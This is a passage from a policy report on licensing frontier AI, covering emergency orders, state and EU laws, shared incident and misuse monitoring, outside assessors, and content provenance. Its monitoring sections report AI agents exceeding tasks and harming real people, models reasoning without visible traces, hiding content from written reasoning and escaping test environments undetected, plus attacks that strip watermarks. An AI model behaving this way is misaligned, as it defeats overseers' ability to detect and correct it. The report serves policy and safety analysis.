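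The Secretary could stop a model with an emergency order. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip these steps if the danger were too imminent. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

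This procedure is fairer than a private letter, but it might not be faster for the developer. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days, and a provisional order could last more than twice as long. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until the Secretary issued a final order. The developer could demand an administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but the decision could take 30 days.

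The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another letter like the one in June, because Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the limit didn't apply.

### Preemption and the state laws

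The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The ban would cover any rule requiring certification before a model is released, so a state couldn't create its own licence based on such a certificate. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kinds of law the provision targets.

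Since January 2026, California's law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a state official to approve a model before its release.

### A bill that would require participation

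The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

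The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't set a score that a model must reach, so a developer could cooperate fully, get alarming results and still deploy. A developer with a harmless model would break the law by not taking part. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, by contrast, depend on how dangerous a model is. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government information about every covered model, but the government would need another power to act on it. Under the bill, the Energy Department would propose a permanent system to Congress, and that system could include such a power.

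Neither bill has become law. The House referred its bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee. Both bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### The European Commission's powers

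The European Union's AI Act doesn't require approval before release either. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bills' threshold. These developers must notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, conducting its own evaluations and requiring developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers may follow an approved code of practice or show that they comply in another way, so the Commission can't withdraw a model merely because its developer rejected the code.

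### The case for a licence, and the doubts

Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in 2023. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after deployment, and models can spread quickly, so punishing a company after harm occurs may be too late. They proposed safety standards, registration and a supervisory authority, and suggested that requiring a licence for wide deployment would prevent more harm than penalties alone. They also warned that licensing could slow innovation and favour established companies.

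The Fable 5 episode supports part of this argument. Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people by the time the government acted, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. A review with the power to delay the launch could have settled the dispute before customers depended on the model. But if officials had tested and approved Fable 5, they missed or accepted the weakness that worried them three days later, and a formal licence would have relied on the same tests.

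*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines whether approval regulation would suit AI models. Such regulation works for medicines partly because a pill stays the same after approval and doctors have some idea which harms to look for. AI developers keep changing their models, and other companies build them into their own products. Regulators may not know which harms to test for, and one user's misuse can hurt many other people. Carpenter and Ezell thought governments should first learn from other AI rules and better testing methods, though they didn't reject approval regulation outright.

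Testing methods had improved by 2026, but the government and Anthropic still disagreed about how serious a single bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale would make it harder for officials to treat similar weaknesses differently.

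Executive discretion is a problem even with good tests. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process based in statute. An agency without enough experts can make the problem worse, because it has to rely on companies' accounts of their own models or on complaints from competitors. The FRONTIER Act would give much of the technical work to private assessors, but there may not be enough qualified ones. The duty to hire an assessor would start no sooner than a year after the government had licensed one with room for clients, so a shortage could delay the duty indefinitely.

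Requiring developers to join a shared system would avoid some of these difficulties. An official can check whether a developer has connected to a monitoring service much more easily than whether its model is safe, and has less room for favouritism. But a dishonest developer could still pass such a check, just as a dishonest phone company can file a convincing plan in the Robocall Mitigation Database. Membership could therefore complement a safety test but not replace one.

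### Which powers could enforce membership?

The table distinguishes between holding back a model because it is dangerous and holding it back because its developer stays outside a shared system. The last two rows describe bills, so nobody can use those powers yet.

| Power | Could it stop a dangerous model? | Could it stop a model because its developer hadn't joined? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, by requiring a licence for foreign users, though the legal basis is disputed | Possibly, if joining were among the developer's commitments |
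| US voluntary framework and accord | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only if the developer had no other adequate way to meet its duties |
| California and New York laws | Not through advance approval | No general membership requirement |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, through an emergency order | Only as a safeguard named in an emergency order |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not on test results alone | Yes, for the federal evaluation programme |

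Of the current American powers in the table, only export controls could plausibly enforce membership, and they are poorly suited to it. The Commerce Department would have to link a developer's absence from the system to a national security risk abroad. It would also be acting against one company at a time, while a shared system needs the same rule for every company. A court might object that the department was using an export law to create a domestic licensing scheme that Congress never authorised.

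The European Commission has a firmer legal basis, but it would have to show that a developer left a risk unaddressed by staying outside the shared system. The developer could answer that its own monitoring was equally good, though that answer would be weaker if the danger showed up only in the companies' combined data.

The FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order to depend on "specified safeguards or security measures". The Secretary could use this to permit a model only while it was connected to a common monitoring service, but the order could apply only during an imminent catastrophic risk and for up to 90 days at a time. Congress could create a lasting condition by amending the bill's registration rule, which would bar large developers from deploying a model without a current disclosure statement. The amendment could require that statement to include proof of membership in the shared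 system.

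## What common monitoring could an AI licence require?

AI developers monitor their users for signs of dangerous misuse. They also monitor their own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) for unauthorised actions. A licence could support this work with four kinds of shared system.

| System | Data that would move | Who would see them | Does its value rise with membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
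| Incident reporting | Date, nature and severity of serious failures | A government office, with lessons passed on to developers | Yes, if developers receive the lessons |
| Exchange of misuse signals | Account identifiers, type of suspected misuse, number of warnings | A clearinghouse and reviewers at each provider | Strongly |
| Agent identifiers and activity records | A signed identifier with each action, and detailed logs on request | Websites would see the identifier, investigators the logs | Strongly for identifiers, less for logs |
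| Standing access for assessors | Internal models, logs, documents and interviews | A small outside team and, in part, the regulator | Somewhat, because the team can compare companies |

### Incident reports

Governments already require some incident reports, but their definitions and deadlines differ. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A developer that follows the European Union's code of practice has between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. California requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, while the European code requires one within five days of the theft, even if no one is hurt.

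The FRONTIER Act would also treat theft on its own as a reportable incident. In the text from the US House of Representatives, reportable incidents include loss of control over a model and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Reports would be confidential, and members of the public could also submit them. Every three months, large developers would also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to notice.

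Developers would benefit from one another's reports because similar failures occur at different organisations. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. If five developers share their reports and each has a 10 percent chance of discovering a particular flaw in a given year, each has a 41 percent chance of learning about it, compared with 10 percent for a developer outside the reporting system.

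That benefit depends on useful details reaching other developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress and the president would get an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information, starting by January 2028. Developers would learn little from it about how to prevent an incident next month. In US aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, removes their names and publishes the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly, so they have less reason to keep quiet.

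Before granting a licence, a regulator could check that the developer has staff on call and can file a complete report about an invented incident, but this wouldn't show whether the company would notice a real one. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of its classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests) had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company with poor monitoring may report few incidents because it finds few. A regulator could test for such gaps by regularly sending harmless requests that the classifier should flag, much as CBRS radios must keep checking in with their database.

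### Twelve requests at four providers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes how developers screen requests with classifiers, verify some users and give trusted users more access. It lists information sharing as a supporting measure, and its members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Little is public about what they exchange. Counting one person's requests across several companies would be a much bigger step.

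Suppose a user makes 12 suspicious requests, three at each of four providers, and each provider reviews an account after five such requests. No provider reviews this user. If the providers pool their counts, the user reaches the review threshold at the fifth request, with seven still to come.

But pooling also adds up innocent users' warnings. Suppose a biology teacher uses all four services and triggers an average of one mistaken warning a month at each, at random. In any month, the teacher has about a 1.5 percent chance of reaching five warnings at one or more providers, but a 37 percent chance of reaching five in the pooled count. If the providers raise the pooled limit to ten, the teacher's chance of a review falls to 0.8 percent, and the user with 12 suspicious requests still exceeds the limit. Pooling can therefore catch more malicious users while disturbing fewer innocent ones, but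 only if the providers set a higher limit for the combined count.

A higher limit also makes full membership more important. If one of the four providers stays out, the pool counts only nine of the 12 requests and nobody reviews the user. Someone who hides the connection between their accounts could also avoid review, so pooling would work best against careless users.

Before granting a licence, a regulator could test a provider's connection by sending artificial warnings about dummy accounts, then checking whether the provider matched them correctly and how soon a person reviewed them. It should also run a large sample of ordinary requests through the provider's detector, because even a very low error rate causes serious problems across so many requests.

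### Ninety true alarms and 100,000 false ones

Suppose 100 of 100 million users are malicious. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else produces 90 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 is malicious. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 1.1 million.

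If a person takes ten minutes to review each alarm, the batch takes almost 17,000 hours, or about nine people's work for a year. A provider that faced a new batch every week would need more than 400 reviewers. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the false alarms, 1,000 innocent people would be under suspicion alongside at most 90 malicious ones. If every provider then banned everyone on the shared list, those 1,000 people would lose access to all the main AI services at once.

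Requiring a second warning would help. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 81 malicious users and about 100 innocent ones would trigger both. In practice, there would be more false alarms because the mistakes would often be related. For example, a toxicologist whose questions trigger a warning at one provider will probably trigger one at the next.

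Providers should therefore treat a shared warning as a reason to look more closely at an account, and a person should decide whether to restrict it. The user should be able to appeal, unless telling them would compromise an investigation. Each provider should make its own decision, so that others don't automatically repeat one company's mistake.

The data need limits as well, because people ask chatbots about their health, their legal problems and their politics. The pool could hold a scrambled account identifier, the category of danger, the date and the number of warnings, without the text of any request. It could cover only a few extreme dangers, such as biological weapons, and delete unconfirmed warnings after a fixed period. Scrambling gives limited protection, since a computer can scramble every possible phone number until one matches. The law would also need to restrict other uses of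 the data, because governments can find new purposes for a safety system, as critics feared with China's monitoring of electric cars. Companies would need to resolve antitrust questions and protect the pooled data from theft.

### Identifiers and records for agents

When an AI agent sends a request to a website, the site's owner often can't tell who operates the agent or whom to contact if it does damage. A signed identifier could show which company vouches for the agent, as a caller ID signature does for a phone call. The developer, or the business using the agent, would keep a detailed record of the agent's actions, which investigators could request after an incident.

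OpenAI began signing web requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025 so that websites could confirm where the requests came from. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for agents, including how to identify them. But developers haven't settled on a common identifier. Until most legitimate agents carry one, websites can't safely block those that don't. Phone companies have the same problem with unsigned calls.

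An identifier that never changed would let websites follow one person's agent across the internet. Agents could instead use temporary identifiers, as some aircraft do. The developer could keep the list that links identifiers to customers, and investigators could consult it only with legal authority.

Developers can keep activity records without waiting for a common identifier. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for the AI evaluation group METR, Rein (2026) points out that agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their logs and written reasoning, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. In an OpenAI case that Rein cites, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the agent.

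Rein argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display agents' actions as carefully as their most important security systems. A regulator could test this before granting a licence. It could give an agent a harmless task in a test environment that keeps its own record, compare that record with the developer's log, and check that the agent has no permission to edit the log. The regulator would need to repeat the test when the developer changed its software.

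### How well monitoring works

Even a leading company's monitoring doesn't yet cover all of its internal AI agent traffic. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's system could review 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. METR also found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI has since said it fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

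Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. The monitor reads the other model's actions and the reasoning that model writes while planning them. This method becomes less useful if the monitored model can do difficult work without writing out its reasoning. In pre-release tests, AISI researchers found that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

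The researchers used mathematics problems to measure how much models can do without visible reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had solved only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

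AISI also instructed models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the runs when it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The developer's safeguards were off during the tests. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that its decline will reverse by itself.

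These artificial tests don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. They do suggest that a licence shouldn't prescribe a particular monitoring method, such as reading an agent's written reasoning, because the method could stop working within a year or two. A regulator could instead require a minimum detection rate in a common set of tests and repeat the tests for each major new model. Even that would need caution, because AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

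### Assessors inside the company

METR's work at Anthropic shows why outside assessors need access to unpublished information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public report also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

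For that review, published in October, METR saw only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't remove anything. On 15 October the company announced much broader access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff could now use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

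It can still remove confidential details. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers learned that the assessors disagreed with Anthropic on an important point but couldn't see much of the evidence.

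A regulator could solve part of this problem by receiving the complete findings. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach to developers' own safety publications. A developer could remove sensitive passages from the public version but would have to explain why and send officials an unredacted copy.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) doubts that it can be, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't simply order those supervisors to leave.

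A licence would address the objection about access, because a developer that shut out its assessors would lose permission to deploy. It wouldn't make assessors more numerous or more independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that assessors disclose financial relationships, work under standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic, which counts against the claim that closeness has made it compliant. But its willingness to criticise a company that invited it in is little evidence of how a less principled assessor would behave.

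Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, assessors see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, and assessors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. A licence could therefore require a developer to open its systems to assessors, but assessors can't yet guarantee that it has hidden nothing important.

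An assessor is useful even if it works at only one company, so the case for sharing one is the weakest of the four. But a team with access to several companies can compare their safeguards and recognise a problem it has seen elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so direct competitors have already accepted the same assessor.

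Before granting a licence, a regulator could confirm that the assessors' accounts work, they can interview staff, and their contract lets them publish conclusions without the developer's approval. The regulator would also have to set an expiry date for the assessors' findings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and recommend combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring.

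### What to require first

An AI licence could already require incident reporting. Developers report to governments under several laws, and the main task is to agree on common definitions, deadlines and a format. The office that receives the reports should also send useful lessons back to developers within weeks.

Regulators could already require the few largest developers to give assessors standing access as a licence condition. Anthropic has shown that such access is practical, and a licence could guarantee what companies now grant voluntarily. Regulators should start with the first two levels of assurance and require cooperation rather than a passing score. They would have to wait until there were enough qualified assessors before extending the requirement to dozens of companies.

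Developers could also keep protected activity records in a common format now, although regulators would need to set a retention period. Common identifiers should go through trials first, because engineers are still developing the standards and the industry could split over them, as it did over car-to-car radio.

The exchange of misuse signals needs the most testing because mistakes could cut innocent people off from important services. A trial could run for a year with several providers, cover only suspected biological weapons work, and require human review of every match. The organisers should publish the number of matches, how many of them the reviewers confirmed, and how many innocent users lost access. They should also count the malicious users whom no single provider would have found. If that number is close to zero, the exchange doesn't justify the loss of privacy and the staff time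 it requires.

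## What provenance system could an AI licence require?

The monitoring described so far happens on computers that a developer or its customers control. Once an image, a recording or a page of text leaves those computers, recipients need another way to find out whether AI made it. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies promised to develop ways to do this, such as watermarking. China, the European Union and California have since made marking compulsory.

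A developer can attach signed metadata to a file, hide a watermark in the content itself, or keep a record of what its models produced.

### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main open standard for signed metadata. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026) that Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers have adopted it. Anthropic now attaches metadata in this format to the images its Claude models create.

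Under the C2PA standard, a program that generates an image writes a short statement of which tool made the file and when. It adds a hash to the statement, which is a number calculated from the image that changes if anyone alters it. The program signs the statement and attaches it to the file with a certificate, as a phone company does with a call. The recipient's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature and certificate. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, that program keeps the first statement and adds a second signed one describing the change.

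A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but the signer may have been wrong, as can happen with signed phone calls. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its cameras' signing service after a user got a camera to sign an image it hadn't captured.

The bigger weakness is that metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot copies only the picture, and many websites delete metadata when they compress an upload, partly to protect users who don't realise a photo can contain their location. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video wasn't real footage, and it put the notice in the description.

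### Watermarks

An image watermark makes small changes to many pixels, in a pattern that software with the right key can detect. An audio watermark changes the sound by amounts too small to hear. The watermark is part of the content, so a good one can survive a screenshot, some cropping and ordinary compression.

A determined person can often remove a watermark. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked images and had a generative model reconstruct them. This removed 93 to 99 percent of the marks made by one method that had resisted older attacks, and left the pictures looking much the same. Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks in 2025 and found none that withstood every kind of distortion they tried.

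A text watermark has to work through the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several tokens are often about equally suitable. In a simple version, a secret key is used to divide the candidates at each step into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count how often the text uses favoured tokens.

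Suppose ordinary writing uses favoured tokens 50 percent of the time and watermarked writing 60 percent. A watermarked passage of 50 tokens would contain about 30 favoured ones, but roughly one ordinary passage in ten would contain at least that many by chance. At 200 tokens, the watermarked passage would contain about 120, which only about one ordinary passage in 350 would reach. At 1,000 tokens, ordinary text would almost never reach the watermarked share. If someone rewrites enough of the 200-token passage to lower its share to 55 percent, about one ordinary passage in ten would contain as many favoured tokens.

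Anthropic's watermark also influences word choice, although the company's method may differ in detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the watermark adds no hidden characters, costs nothing extra to generate and can't identify a person, organisation or chat. Stanciuc adds that, according to Anthropic, it survives copying and light editing. Some critics argue that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

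### Stored records

A developer can also leave the content unmarked and keep a record of it. Someone who finds a suspicious image or text submits it to the developer, whose software checks it against the record. An exact copy is easy to match, but recognising a cropped picture or a rewritten text requires a fingerprint that tolerates such changes.

Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this method on text in 2023, using a database of 15 million AI-written passages. Their search recognised 80 to 97 percent of the passages after another program paraphrased them, and wrongly matched 1 percent of human writing. Searching stored records can therefore identify AI text even after rewriting that would destroy a watermark. But a 1 percent error rate would produce far too many false alarms for a large platform to label text automatically.

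Records also create the greatest privacy risk, because they could cover everything people ask an AI system to write. A developer could store only fingerprints of the text, but anyone with a copy of a document could still use them to check whether AI had helped write it.

| Technique | What a match shows | What usually defeats it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Who signed the file, and that it hasn't changed | Screenshots, uploads that delete metadata | Anyone with software for the standard |
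| Watermark | That a particular developer's system probably made the content | Heavy editing, paraphrasing, deliberate removal | Usually the developer, or others it gives a detector |
| Stored record | That the content closely resembles a recorded output | Large changes, deleted or missing records | The developer |

Metadata has a common standard but is easy to lose, while watermarks last longer but usually need the developer's own detector. A developer can combine them by hiding a short code in the image as a watermark. The code leads to a stored copy of the signed statement, so the statement can still be recovered if a website deletes the metadata.

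### Why platforms matter as much as developers

Suppose 80 percent of AI images come from developers that mark their output, 70 percent of those marks survive until someone sees the image on a social platform, and platforms read 60 percent of the surviving marks. Only about 34 percent of AI images would then end up with a label (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6).

If half of all images on the platforms are AI-made, about 17 of every 100 images carry an AI label. Of the 83 without one, 33 are AI-made. A viewer who assumes that unlabelled images are genuine would be wrong 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no labels.

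The next table changes one or more of these assumptions.

| Assumption | AI images with a label | AI share of unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 34% | 40% |
| Every developer marks its output | 42% | 37% |
| Platforms read 90% of surviving marks | 50% | 33% |
| Platforms read 90% and also stop deleting marks, so that 90% survive | 65% | 26% |
| Both of those, and every developer marks its output | 81% | 16% |
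| Every developer marks its output, but platforms read nothing | 0% | 50% |

Extending a marking duty to the last fifth of AI images would help less than getting platforms to read the marks that already reach them. Platforms also affect whether marks survive, because they decide whether to delete metadata. A licence that binds only developers could miss most of the possible benefit.

Real platforms may label AI-generated posts less reliably than those in the example. In 2025 the publication Indicator tested five platforms with 516 AI-generated posts, and they correctly labelled about 30 percent. The comparable figure in the example would be 42 percent if nearly all of those posts came from generators that mark their output.

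The example also treats every image alike, but people who want to deceive will try harder to remove the mark. If only 10 percent of marks on deceptive images survived, platforms would label about 5 percent of those images. The labels could then make the unlabelled deceptive images more convincing. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines that had no warning.

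Platforms can reduce this false confidence by stating that they found no provenance data, so that viewers don't take the absence of a label as approval. Cameras that sign genuine photographs would also help, but people whose cameras don't sign pictures would find it harder to convince anyone that their pictures were real. If 15 of the 50 genuine images in the example carried a camera's signature, viewers could trust those 15, but AI images would make up 49 percent of the remaining images, up from 40 percent.

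### China's labels

China's rules cover both ends of this chain. Four central government agencies issued the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) in March of that year, and the rules took effect in September. A service that generates content must add a visible label and hidden, machine-readable metadata. The compulsory national standard GB 45438-2025 sets the format. The metadata identifies the content as AI-made and includes the service provider's name or code and a number for the item.

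Platforms must check posts for the hidden label. If it is present, the platform labels the post as AI-generated. If it is missing but the user discloses using AI, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If the user doesn't disclose AI use but the platform detects signs of it, the platform labels the post as suspected AI-generated. These three labels give viewers a better idea of how strong the evidence is than a single label would.

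The rules also prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025). A user can ask a service for content without a visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a log of the request for at least six months. The user gives up some privacy by asking, because Chinese online services must verify their users' real identities. The item number in the hidden label could also connect a post to its author if the provider keeps records linking the two.

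Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had measures in place when enforcement began. The rules set no fines of their own, so regulators punish violations under other laws. Lexology's *China makes AI labelling a compliance priority for online platforms* (2026) reports that enforcement expanded in May 2026, eight months after it began. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* calls compliance "a spectrum rather than a binary" and describes how regulators use repeated campaigns to keep violations within a tolerable range.

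### Filing before launch

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to complete a security assessment and a filing before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The company tests its own model, documents its training data and safeguards, and applies to the provincial internet regulator. The provincial regulator runs its own tests and passes the application to the national regulator, which publishes a list of the services it has accepted. By the end of 2024 the list had 302 entries, and another 105 products built on listed models had gone through a simpler local registration.

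The consultancy Asia Growth Partners explains in *AI-generated content labeling measures* that companies must submit material about their labelling when they complete the filing and the security assessment. App stores also check an app's labelling before they accept it, so they can refuse an unlabelled service even if the regulator overlooks the problem.

This combination has nearly every part of the conditional permission that this report examines. The national standard provides a common protocol, the list of filed services acts as a register, and a service can be refused before launch. Competing platforms can read one another's labels, so each new participant makes the system more useful. The only missing part is a central operator, but a labelling system hardly needs one if every platform can read the common format.

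China therefore has a working example of the legal arrangement, but there is much less evidence that labelling decides who may launch. The filing tests concentrate on the content of a model's answers. Guidance from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and requires acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of test questions. A chatbot is probably much more likely to fail for a political answer than for poor metadata. The repeated campaigns also suggest that approval before launch doesn't keep labels in place afterwards, so regulators have to catch many violations as they would without a filing system.

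A democratic government could make permission to deploy depend on using a common label without copying the political tests. A later government could still add its own grounds for refusal, as happened with US equipment authorization.

### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while older ones had until 2 December 2026 under an amendment adopted in July.

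That extension has ended. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum fine as the one for developers of general-purpose models. It is too early to measure compliance for older systems, which include most of the chatbots and image generators that people were using last summer.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, officials have formally found it adequate, so a developer that follows it has a recognised way to meet its duties. Anthropic has signed it as a provider of both models and systems, and applies its marks worldwide. Marking all output may be simpler than marking only European output for a company that runs one service in many countries, so a rule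 in one large market can raise coverage elsewhere.

Organisations that use AI to publish have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. But Article 50 doesn't require social platforms to read the hidden marks. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes only as one step the largest platforms can take to reduce serious risks.

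Brittney Ball objects to this gap in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). A developer can fully comply, and someone who receives the image in a group chat will still learn nothing from the mark. This is the row of the worked example in which every developer marks its output and no platform reads the marks. Europe will do better than that row because some platforms read marks voluntarily, but the law lets platforms decide whether to do so. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge similarly argues, in an article that Uuk summarises, that developers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible.

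### California

California has the most complete provenance chain on paper. Its AI Transparency Act began as SB 942 in 2024, and AB 853 extended it to platforms, hosting sites and cameras in 2025. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2026. Two bills changing the Act again became law on 30 September, when the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced the new protections.

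The law originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. *SB 1000* (CalMatters, 2026) removes that threshold with immediate effect, so almost any image, video or audio generator that the California public can use now has to comply. Text is exempt from marking. The hidden disclosure must give the developer's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or only altered the content. It can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that does. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible, and C2PA metadata alone would probably not meet that standard.

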